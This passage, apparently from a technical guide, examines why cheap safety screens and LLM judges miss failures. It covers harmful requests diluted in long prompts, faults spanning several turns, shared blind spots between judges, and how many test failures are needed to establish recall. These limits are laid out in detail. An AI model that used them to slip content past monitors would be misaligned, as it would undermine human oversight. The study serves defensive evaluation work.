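Averaging misses the request in the longer prompt, because 980 harmless tokens outweigh 20 harmful ones. Taking the highest token score catches the request at any length, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm, and longer texts contain more odd tokens. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores 5 by chance, the false positive rate is 0.4% for 40-token prompts, about 10% for 1,000-token prompts and almost 100% for 100,000-token prompts. Averaging within a short window and taking the highest window score classifies all three texts correctly, because a harmful request usually covers several tokens in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) averages its probe's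 scores over a sliding window so that one spurious token cannot flag a whole text.

An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should get more weight. This delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token in the example gets 50 times the weight of a harmless one, the pooled score stays above 0 until the prompt contains 5,000 harmless tokens.

Kramár and colleagues measured the effect in their probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of under 10,000 tokens and on very long ones.

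| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, switched to highest tokens after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
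| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe was almost as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts and nearly useless on long ones. A developer who had tested it only on short prompts would not have known this. Flash did slightly better on long prompts than on short ones, so it would have caught most of the attacks the probe missed if it had received them. A cascade that escalates only uncertain scores might not send them, because dilution makes a harmful text's score look like a harmless one's.

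The window design recovered nearly all the lost recall without any long training prompts. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to find a probe that missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts worked too, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Dilution also hurt Flash Lite, a cheaper language model, which missed more than half of the long attacks.

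These results come from screening prompts rather than outputs, and the long prompts were synthetic. The researchers had Gemini recall public code repositories related to a request, then put the request before the code, after it, or just ahead of the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far longer than most outputs. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for its set of long attacks, 1,718 prompts in one place and 436 in another (after overlaps with the training data were removed). The gap between 88% and 6% is far too large to be chance at either size, but the differences among the better probes may be due to chance.

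In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found the same weakness, at much shorter lengths, in classifiers that read the text itself. They embedded short harmful prompts and model responses in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 open safety classifiers on the result, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, average recall fell from 76% to 25%. The share of harmless texts that passed hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the drop.

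To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues also filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so length seems to explain about a third of the original loss, and dilution most of the rest. In another test, keeping only the harmful passage raised average recall for six classifiers from 48% to 70%. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24%, so shortening a text helps only if the harmful part stays in.

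Classifiers varied a great deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b still caught 69% of harmful passages at the greatest length, while WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 86% to almost zero. Part of WildGuard's drop came from the 40% of its answers at that length that contained no readable verdict, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that some models, including Llama 3.3, sometimes refuse to judge harmful content, which also leaves no verdict. A screen should send outputs without a verdict to review, because treating a missing verdict as a pass could let through the most harmful outputs.

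A longer text can also remove a cue that the proxy learned in training. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes two small judges, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, that were fine-tuned to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy from 5.5% and 51% to nearly 100%. But when the researchers extended the transcripts past the error, leaving the error at the same step, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points. The fine-tuned judges apparently relied on where the agent's recorded reasoning stopped, which would not help with transcripts from a live system.

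A developer can test for both problems by adding harmless text around failures that the screen already catches and checking whether the scores fall. If they do, splitting each output into pieces is a simple remedy. Chen and colleagues had classifiers judge pieces of 64 to 512 words separately and flagged the whole text if any piece was flagged. Without splitting, the average F1 of six classifiers, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 83 on the shortest texts to 40 on the longest. With splitting, it fell from 85 to 79. On two sets of lengthened model responses, splitting raised average F1 from 52 to 78 and from 54 to 76.

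Splitting texts takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. Chen and colleagues split only texts that the classifier had passed whole, but when failures are rare, nearly all texts pass, so the classifier processes most texts twice. If a classifier flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it will flag at least one piece in 47% of harmless texts that contain 64 pieces. The F1 scores come from test sets with many harmful texts, so they don't show how large the review queue would be at a base rate of 0.2%. The reference evaluator may also need its texts split. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed while adding harmless ones, and general-purpose language models found fewer of the harmful sentences as a result.

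### Faults that only show across several turns

Splitting a conversation makes failures harder to catch when they depend on how one part relates to another. Suppose a customer tells an ordering agent about a dairy allergy, then asks it to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation looks fine by itself, but it is unsafe if the customer added something containing dairy to the cart several turns earlier.

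*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated system held conversations with the agent in English and Mandarin, usually with five to nine customer turns. A language model judged each conversation, and a separate release gate decided whether it passed. Zhang and colleagues compared these automatic checks with human reviewers, who read whole transcripts and the agent's tool calls.

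In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. In a larger, overlapping batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate flagged none of them. Both samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for recall are 6% to 55% in the first batch and 0% to 14% in the second.

Despite the gate's record, the judge did catch some problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice" because its rubric had no better category. The rubric covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. Reviewers confirmed 30 recurring faults over the whole project, and half of them concerned order tracking, guardrails, recovery from interruptions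 or safety, none of which had a category in the rubric.

Better labels would not have changed the outcome, because no one had connected the judge's scores to the release gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed single-turn rule. It passed all 220 conversations. In an earlier set of 381, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded, and it passed all 144 in which the agent responded and the judge noted a quality problem. A failure rate of zero on this gate therefore gives no information about quality, and no statistical correction can recover the true rate from it.

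Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor routing caused more of the misses than poor detection, but their data only partly support this. They sorted the notes by keyword and do not report how many were right, or how many of the 23 confirmed defects had a note. A judge whose notes mention possible faults in 57% of conversations may also be raising many false alarms. The researchers rate detection by type of fault, but without giving counts. Their ratings range from moderate for an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language to almost none when the customer refers back to an earlier proposal.

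The study covers one agent, and its test conversations deliberately included many complicated orders, which probably made the checks look worse than they would on ordinary traffic. The human count of 23 defects may be too low, because only one analyst reviewed that batch. When two people independently labelled another 80 conversations, one found faults in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were real faults that one of them had missed.

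The Gemini probes give clearer evidence that a cheap proxy can miss what an expensive evaluator catches in a conversation. Kramár and colleagues tested them on synthetic conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of these, the 10-token window probe 26%, the ordinary attention probe 36%, and the averaging probe 63%. The 10-token window worked well on long prompts but is less suited to intent that builds gradually. The probes' training data included only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help. The moving-average probe missed 5% but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

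Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge a record of what changed at each turn, including the cart, any open proposal and any allergies the customer has mentioned, to deal with faults that span turns. They also propose adding the missing categories and failing any conversation that scores badly in one of them. They have tested neither idea. They expect new categories alone to improve the labels more than the detection. Developers can look for missing categories in their own rubrics by reading a sample of the judge's notes and checking whether each label fits.

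A fine-tuned proxy must also be retrained to cover a new category. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found that none of the specialised judges it tested could handle custom criteria outside their intended use.

### Errors that take work to find

An evaluator can catch some failures, such as an insult, just by reading the output, but to find a wrong step in a proof it has to do part of the proof itself. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding, Li and colleagues found that among verdicts given with at least 90% confidence, 6.5% of JEV's were wrong, compared with 2.0% of GPT-6's.

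Jayarao and colleagues show that letting a small judge reason before its verdict helps mostly with this second kind of failure. Reasoning raised their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77% to 96% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat. The reasoning questions took about two and a half times as much computation as they did without reasoning, so it makes sense to turn reasoning on only for outputs that need it.

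A cheap judge can look as good as an expensive one if it is tested on the wrong kind of question. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive GPT-4o each chose the better of two answers 60.7% of the time on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. On its reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored 62.8% and GPT-4o-mini scored 52.0%, barely better than guessing.

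Training can make up for some of the missing reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned small judges on the verdicts of a 120-billion-parameter model, which greatly narrowed the gap between judges that reasoned and judges that didn't. But the test questions came from the same data mixture as the training questions, and overall agreement cannot show whether the judges learned to check answers or only to recognise typical bad ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that, on difficult questions, weaker judges became much less consistent when they gave verdicts without explanations, while some of the strongest stayed as consistent as before.

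When small judges make mistakes, they often accept a wrong answer, which for a screen is a miss. *SLMJury* found that 60% to 65% of the errors of its three best small judges were of this kind when they could write only ten tokens. (The split depends on how many wrong answers the tests contained, so it isn't a miss rate.)

Presentation can hide an error too. Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair without improving it. Their 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 74% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. Li and colleagues took 245 difficult pairs and doubled the length of the wrong answer with irrelevant text. Llama 3.3 70B was right about both the original and the padded version of a pair only 32% of the time. When the researchers instead rewrote both answers in a formal style, it was right about both versions 74% of the time, so the extra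 length seems to have misled it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% on both tests. At least one of the study's seven judges had already misjudged each of these 245 pairs, so the percentages would be higher on ordinary pairs.

More expensive judges are not always harder to mislead with presentation. JudgeBench-Pro is a version of JudgeBench with features that researchers added to mislead judges. Compared with the original, average scores on three measures fell by 39 points for GPT-4o and 29 for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. But among Anthropic's models, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 47 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.

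The proxy sometimes has low confidence when it makes these errors, so a cascade can escalate them. When it doesn't, a developer can rejudge a sample of passed outputs with reasoning turned on and see which types of verdict change. Those types can go straight to the expensive evaluator, whatever the proxy's confidence. Escalation helps only where the expensive evaluator does better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), JEV and the judges behind it often made the same mistakes, particularly where JEV was most confident.

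### Languages with less training data

Proxies learn mostly from English, and their recall in other languages may be lower. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers in African languages, and every model family did best in English, where one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an F1 of 98.6. *UbuntuGuard* calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they do not carry over to languages with little training data.

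Reasoning also helps with multilingual evaluation. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter judge of Jayarao and colleagues averaged 76% without reasoning and 84% with it, each roughly four or five points below the corresponding English average. An average over languages can hide a very low score in one of them.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older experiment with 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. In the original experiment, models gave unsafe answers much more often in languages with little training data, but that gap has largely closed for the leading models. These results concern the models' own answers, not their verdicts on other models' answers, but they suggest that a strong general model might be a reasonable reference evaluator in Swahili even where a small classifier is not.

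Developers usually get training data for a cheap multilingual classifier by translation. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity, picks 13 well-resourced ones, with one or two from each group, and trains a small encoder on safety data translated into them. The encoder is meant to work in the other 87 languages without any examples of them. A developer would still need to test it in each language users write in, preferably on texts written by native speakers, because translated test data may lack slang and local insults.

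### Measuring recall for each kind of output

An average can hide all of these weaknesses. To find them, a developer has to calculate recall separately for each kind of output, called a slice.

1. Choose the slices before looking at any results, by length, number of turns, language and type of failure.
2. Collect known failures for each slice. If a slice has too few, make longer, translated or multi-turn versions of failures that the screen catches, and have the reference evaluator confirm that each version is still a failure.
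3. Run the screen at the threshold it uses in production and count the failures it flags. Treat missing verdicts as the live system would.
4. Calculate recall for each slice with a confidence interval, and the false positive rate on sound outputs of the same kind.
5. Test any weak slice again on new cases, since among many small slices a few will look bad by chance.

Here is how the 200 failures in the running example might divide. The screen catches 180 of them, so overall recall is 90%.

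| Slice | Failures | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short, one turn | 152 | 149 | 98% |
| English, short, several turns | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| English, long | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Other languages, short | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The screen caught only 1 of the 12 failures in long outputs, and the 11 it missed account for more than half of its 20 misses. Although the sample is small, the result is clear enough to act on, because the 95% confidence interval for recall on long outputs runs from 0.2% to 38%. A breakdown by language alone would have shown recall of 91% for English and 81% for other languages, and the developer might have spent months on translation. The interval for other languages runs from 54% to 96%, so the developer needs more cases before deciding whether there is a problem.

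Overall recall is an average of the slices, weighted by how many failures each contains. If *w* is a slice's share of all failures and *r* its recall,

overall recall = Σ *wr*

Overall recall can therefore fall when the traffic changes, even if the screen works as before. Suppose a new feature encourages longer outputs, and the number of long failures rises from 12 to 60. At 8% recall the screen flags about 5 of them, and overall recall drops from 90% to 74%.

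A judge's accuracy needs to be reported separately for each type of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on the 139 difficult pairs that Li and colleagues used to test for omissions. It chose correctly in 81% of pairs where the wrong answer contained an invented fact, but in only 37% of the 30 pairs where the wrong answer left out an important qualification.

Once a developer finds a weak slice, the quickest remedy may be to stop using the proxy there. If 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs are long, the screen already flags about 50 of them. Sending the other 950 to the reference evaluator would catch up to 11 more failures and raise overall recall to 95.5%. Reviewers would read about 86 extra outputs per failure found, compared with 29 in the existing queue and 500 in a random sample of all outputs.

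## Errors that the cheap and the expensive evaluator share

Escalation corrects a proxy's mistake only if the reference evaluator judges the same output correctly. If both make the same mistake, the developer sees two matching verdicts and has no reason to look further.

### Two judges who are each 90% accurate

Suppose two judges label the same 1,000 outputs as sound or failed, and each mislabels 100 of them. How often they agree depends on how many outputs they both mislabel.

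| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Only the first judge wrong | 90 | 20 |
| Only the second judge wrong | 90 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Share of each judge's errors that disagreement exposes | 90% | 20% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The judges in the second column agree far more often, but they are no more accurate. A developer who investigated every disagreement between them would find only a fifth of each judge's errors. If both judges have error rate *e*,

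share of errors exposed = (1 − agreement) / 2*e*

For judges of a given accuracy, higher agreement means that fewer errors are detected. But the developer can observe only the agreement, not *e*. Two judges who are each 98% accurate, with independent errors, would also agree 96% of the time.

Shared errors also inflate the proxy's measured recall. Suppose the reference evaluator in the running example misses 20 of the 200 failures, as the proxy does, and 16 of them are the same ones. The reference evaluator then confirms 176 of the 180 failures that the screen flags. If it also read everything the screen passed, it would find only 4 more, for a total of 180. The developer would therefore measure the proxy's recall as 176 out of 180, or 98%, when it is really 90%. If the errors were independent, the measured recall would be 162 out of 180, which is the correct 90%.

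### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share mistakes much more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the overlap, because two models that both answered correctly would both be marked wrong.

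Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took the observed agreement between two models and subtracted the amount that their accuracy alone would predict. They too found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Two judges can't catch each other's errors if they fail on the same outputs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err together on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.56. At that correlation and an error rate of 8%, comparing two of these judges would expose only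 about 40% of either one's errors, because both would make the other 60%.

Errors overlap much less between a weak judge and a strong one. The average correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges was only 0.07. The small judges were right 66% of the time and the frontier judges 89%, so a frontier judge would repeat only about 14% of a small judge's errors and correct the rest if those cases were escalated.

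A better proxy makes fewer errors for escalation to correct, and strong judges are likely to make a larger share of the remaining errors too. JEV, the commercial judge that Li and colleagues ran before GPT-6, was right on 99.8% of the cases that the other 13 language-model judges all got right, so it was almost never the only judge to get a case wrong.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors a cascade is least likely to escalate. They had JEV and three low-priced language models grade the same texts on ordered scales, then took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. The three language models repeated JEV's exact wrong grade in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these 84 cases (96.0%). Shared habits such as strict grading would predict only 50.3%, based on how often the models gave that wrong grade on other cases with the same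 criterion and correct grade.

Using a higher-priced model from each of the three vendors hardly helped, and the figure was 94.8%. Perplexity's Decider, a second model that returns only probabilities, did somewhat better. The low-priced judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade that started with JEV and escalated to the low-priced judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

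Some of these errors may not be errors, though. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors fell on cases where the raters disagreed with one another. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. A developer should therefore check whether a shared "error" comes from an unclear policy before retraining the proxy.

### What strong judges miss

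A reference evaluator that misses many failures makes many errors that a proxy can share. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on the work of AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports from them. They had a language model plant one failure at a known place in each recorded run or finished report. Two people then confirmed that the altered version contained the failure and the original did not. Each judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

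| Planted failure | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: analysis | 57.5% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| Reasoning: structure | 48.3% | 37.9% | 20.7% | 41.4% |
| Reasoning: faithfulness | 38.0% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 33.8% |
| Tool use: structure | 36.4% | 63.6% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Tool use: faithfulness | 28.4% | 59.7% | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Tool use: groundedness | 24.1% | 46.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
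| Report: relevance | 43.1% | 39.7% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Report: faithfulness | 43.4% | 51.8% | 37.3% | 33.7% |
| Report: expression | 43.3% | 43.3% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Report: synthesis | 65.5% | 55.2% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

The best overall scores were 45.7% on 140 reasoning failures, 54.5% on 132 tool-use failures and 47.5% on 200 report failures. Judging by the percentages, only 11 of the tool-use failures were structural mistakes, which seemed easy for GPT-5.4. Judges did worse when they had to check a claim or a step against the evidence. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, was the best of the 14 judges on reasoning but succeeded on only 27.3% of the tool-use failures, half the best score. A judge that does well on one kind of failure may therefore do poorly on another.

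A tie counted as a miss, so a judge that noticed the failure but gave both versions 8 out of 10 received no credit. These percentages therefore don't measure recall. When GPT-5.4 scored individual steps instead of the whole run, its success rate on reasoning failures rose from 37% to 56%, so some of the misses occurred because the failure was diluted across the whole run. Newer judges may also do better.

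Judges are lenient towards natural failures too. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

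An older study shows the same weakness and suggests that a model may be especially poor at finding its own mistakes. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) collected 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three kinds of task, and experts marked the errors. The table gives the share of errors each judge caught.

| Task and author of the answers | GPT-4 as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Human experts |
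|---|---|---|---|
| Writing mathematics problems, GPT-4 | 59.5% | 35.9% | 81.8% |
| Writing mathematics problems, Llama 2 | 86.9% | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| Checking claims against evidence, GPT-4 | 11.9% | 38.6% | 95.5% |
| Checking claims against evidence, Llama 2 | 54.8% | 32.6% | 100% |
| Spotting unanswerable questions, GPT-4 | 12.6% | 26.4% | 86.4% |
| Spotting unanswerable questions, Llama 2 | 62.1% | 13.3% | 100% |

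On the last two tasks, Claude 3 Opus caught more of GPT-4's errors than GPT-4 did, but fewer of Llama 2's. GPT-4's low recall on its own answers therefore cannot be explained only by a stronger model making subtler errors, since that would not change which judge found more. These models are long obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges, but the reversal is still good evidence that a judge's ability to find errors depends partly on which model wrote the answer.

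### Self-preference and the student's teacher

If a model has learned a wrong date for an event, it will write that date in an answer and accept it when judging. Such shared gaps in knowledge may contribute to self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. Another possible cause is that the judge rates familiar wording higher.

Choosing a judge from another company does not necessarily remove the bias. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For instance, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1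 70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had one model judge others, using its own answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake.

The bias does not appear in every test. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong and colleagues checked whether five judges favoured dental coaching models that came from their own model family or were trained on text it had generated. No judge met the criterion for bias. However, the study had no expert grades to compare the judges with, and failing to detect a bias on one task is weak evidence that there is none.

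The risk of shared errors is greatest when one model writes the outputs, labels the training data and reviews the escalated cases. If that model writes a false claim and then labels it correct, the cheap evaluator learns to pass it. If the cheap evaluator escalates the claim anyway, the same model clears it. A cheap evaluator that copied GPT-4's judgments perfectly on the unanswerable questions would agree with GPT-4 100% of the time and catch 12.6% of GPT-4's errors.

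Real student models also share many of their teachers' errors. How2Judge's teacher, GPT-5, made more than two-thirds of the same errors as How2Judge, about four times the overlap expected if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap probably comes from examples that any model would find hard, but using a teacher from a different model family than the generator at least avoids adding the generator's blind spots to the labels.

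### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to ask several judges and combine their verdicts. If there are *n* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*,

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Hossain and colleagues ran five small models with two prompts each, which gave ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula, they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so adding more judges of this sort would not bring it to 5, and for judges as correlated as the three frontier models it stays below 2. (It describes how precisely a panel estimates an average, not how accurate its majority vote is.)

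Ignoring the correlation between votes overstates the strength of the evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the panel preferred one set of answers. The result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

The benefit of mixing judges from different companies seems to depend on the companies. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of planted failures in 2,904 coding sessions. Errors were closely correlated among Claude models (up to 0.78) and between two GPT models (0.76), and the best panels of two or three models always mixed families. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from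 the same one. The two results are compatible, because Hossain and colleagues' same-company judges were all Gemini models, and Gemini was the one family in which Apollo Research found no strong correlation.

The gains from mixing judges were small. Apollo Research's best panel of three had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference ratings and cost about twice as much as the best single judge, which had a correlation of 0.90. The reference ratings also came from a panel of models, so an error common to all of them would count as correct.

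Majority voting works especially poorly when most judges miss most failures. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the failures, the vote would have caught only about 4%, so the judges must largely have caught, and missed, the same ones. Rejecting feedback whenever four judges objected raised recall to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose that threshold. Even this rule missed more than two-thirds of the failures, because a panel cannot catch a failure that all its judges miss.

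### Human review of disagreements and agreements

Having people review only the cases where two judges disagree makes good use of their time, but it cannot reveal errors the judges share. In the two-by-two example, people would review 180 disagreements between the independent judges and find 90 errors by each. They would review only 40 disagreements between the judges whose errors are mostly shared, find 20 errors by each, and miss the 80 shared errors. The smaller number of disagreements could easily be mistaken for a sign of quality.

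Li and colleagues had a person re-examine the benchmark labels that JEV or GPT-6 disputed. This check can expose a wrong label even when both judges agree with each other. But nobody re-examined the cases where both judges matched the label, so an error shared by the label and both judges would have gone unnoticed. A live system has no benchmark labels, so only disagreements between the judges are visible.

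To find shared errors, people also have to review cases where the judges agree, without seeing the verdicts. In the example, 8.3% of the agreed verdicts are wrong when errors are mostly shared, so a random sample of 50 would contain about four errors and would have only about a 1% chance of containing none. In the running example, though, the 16 shared misses are spread among nearly 95,000 passed outputs, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly contain none.

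Two cheaper checks can also reveal errors that every judge makes. The developer can replace the judge with a program for anything a program can verify, such as whether code runs or a quotation appears in its source. For other faults, the developer can plant known failures, as Wang and colleagues did, and count how many both evaluators miss. This needs little human labelling even when natural failures are rare, but it tests only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

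## Rare and severe failures

A developer needs known failures to train the proxy, set its threshold and test the result, and should use different failures for each step. Suppose the reference evaluator checks all 100,000 outputs in the running example and finds all 200 failures. The developer might train on 100, set the threshold with 40 and test on the remaining 60.

Samples this small give imprecise estimates of recall. A threshold that misses 4 of the 40 failures has an observed recall of 90%, but the true recall could be anywhere from 76% to 97%. If one failure in 20 is severe, the 200 failures include only ten severe ones, of which five go to training, two to setting the threshold and three to the test. Catching all three would show, with 95% confidence, only that recall on severe failures is at least 37%.

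### How many failures a test needs

A screen with recall *r* has a probability of *r*ⁿ of catching all *n* failures in a random test set. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the test has to be long enough that a screen with exactly 95% recall would get a perfect result at most 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 failures, and the screen has to catch them all. If 0.2% of outputs are failures, the developer would have to review about 29,500 randomly chosen outputs on average to find 59, and about 36,000 to have a 95% chance of finding that many.

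| Recall to show | Failures needed, all caught | Outputs to review at 0.2% | Outputs to review at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 14,500 | 145,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 29,500 | 295,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 149,500 | 1,495,000 |

Even a screen with 99% recall has only a 55% chance of passing such a test by catching all 59 failures. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer. With 124 failures and at most two misses allowed, the same screen passes 87% of the time, and a pass still shows at least 95% recall. The developer has to fix the number of allowed misses in advance.

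Human review of 29,500 outputs at $1 each costs $29,500. Having a language model review them at one cent each would cost $295, but the test of the screen would then leave out every failure the model doesn't recognise. The failures for the test can't come from flagged outputs, because the screen has already caught those.

### Weighing failures by harm

Ordinary recall treats a clumsy insult and usable instructions for a weapon as equal. Severity-weighted recall counts each failure in proportion to the harm it would do:

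severity-weighted recall = total harm of the failures flagged / total harm of all failures

Suppose 198 of the 200 failures each do one unit of harm and the other two each do 99. Screen A misses only the two severe failures, while Screen B misses only 40 of the minor ones.

| | All failures | Caught by screen A | Caught by screen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failures (harm of 1 each) | 198 | 198 | 158 |
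| Severe failures (harm of 99 each) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total harm | 396 | 198 | 356 |
| Recall | | 99% | 80% |
| Severity-weighted recall | | 50% | 90% |

Screen A catches 99% of failures but prevents only half of the harm. The second figure depends on the severity weights, which are partly a matter of judgement. If a severe failure did only ten times as much harm as a minor one, screen A would have a severity-weighted recall of 91% and screen B 82%, so their order would reverse. It makes sense to calculate severity-weighted recall for several plausible weights.

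The weighted figure is also much less certain than the ordinary one, because it depends mostly on two outputs. These 200 failures are about as informative as eight equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². A developer should also report how many severe failures the test contained and how many the screen caught, as for any other slice.

A proxy can end up like screen A through ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all examples. Suppose a training set has 1,000 failures and 1,000 sound outputs, and ten of the failures are severe. Raising the proxy's probability of failure from 10% to 90% on all ten severe failures reduces the total loss by about 22. Raising its confidence in the correct label from 90% to 91% on the other 1,990 examples reduces the loss by about the same amount. Training therefore doesn't favour the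 first improvement, and the second may well be easier if the severe failures look unlike the rest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why language models produce very bad outputs on a few rare inputs.

The usual remedy is to multiply each example's loss by a weight for its severity. With a weight of 99, the ten severe failures count as much as 990 ordinary examples. This increases their influence on training, but the student may memorise them without learning what makes such outputs dangerous. The weights also inflate the student's scores, so developers have to recalibrate the scores before using a threshold based on how harmful each type of error is.

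### Finding the rare bad summaries

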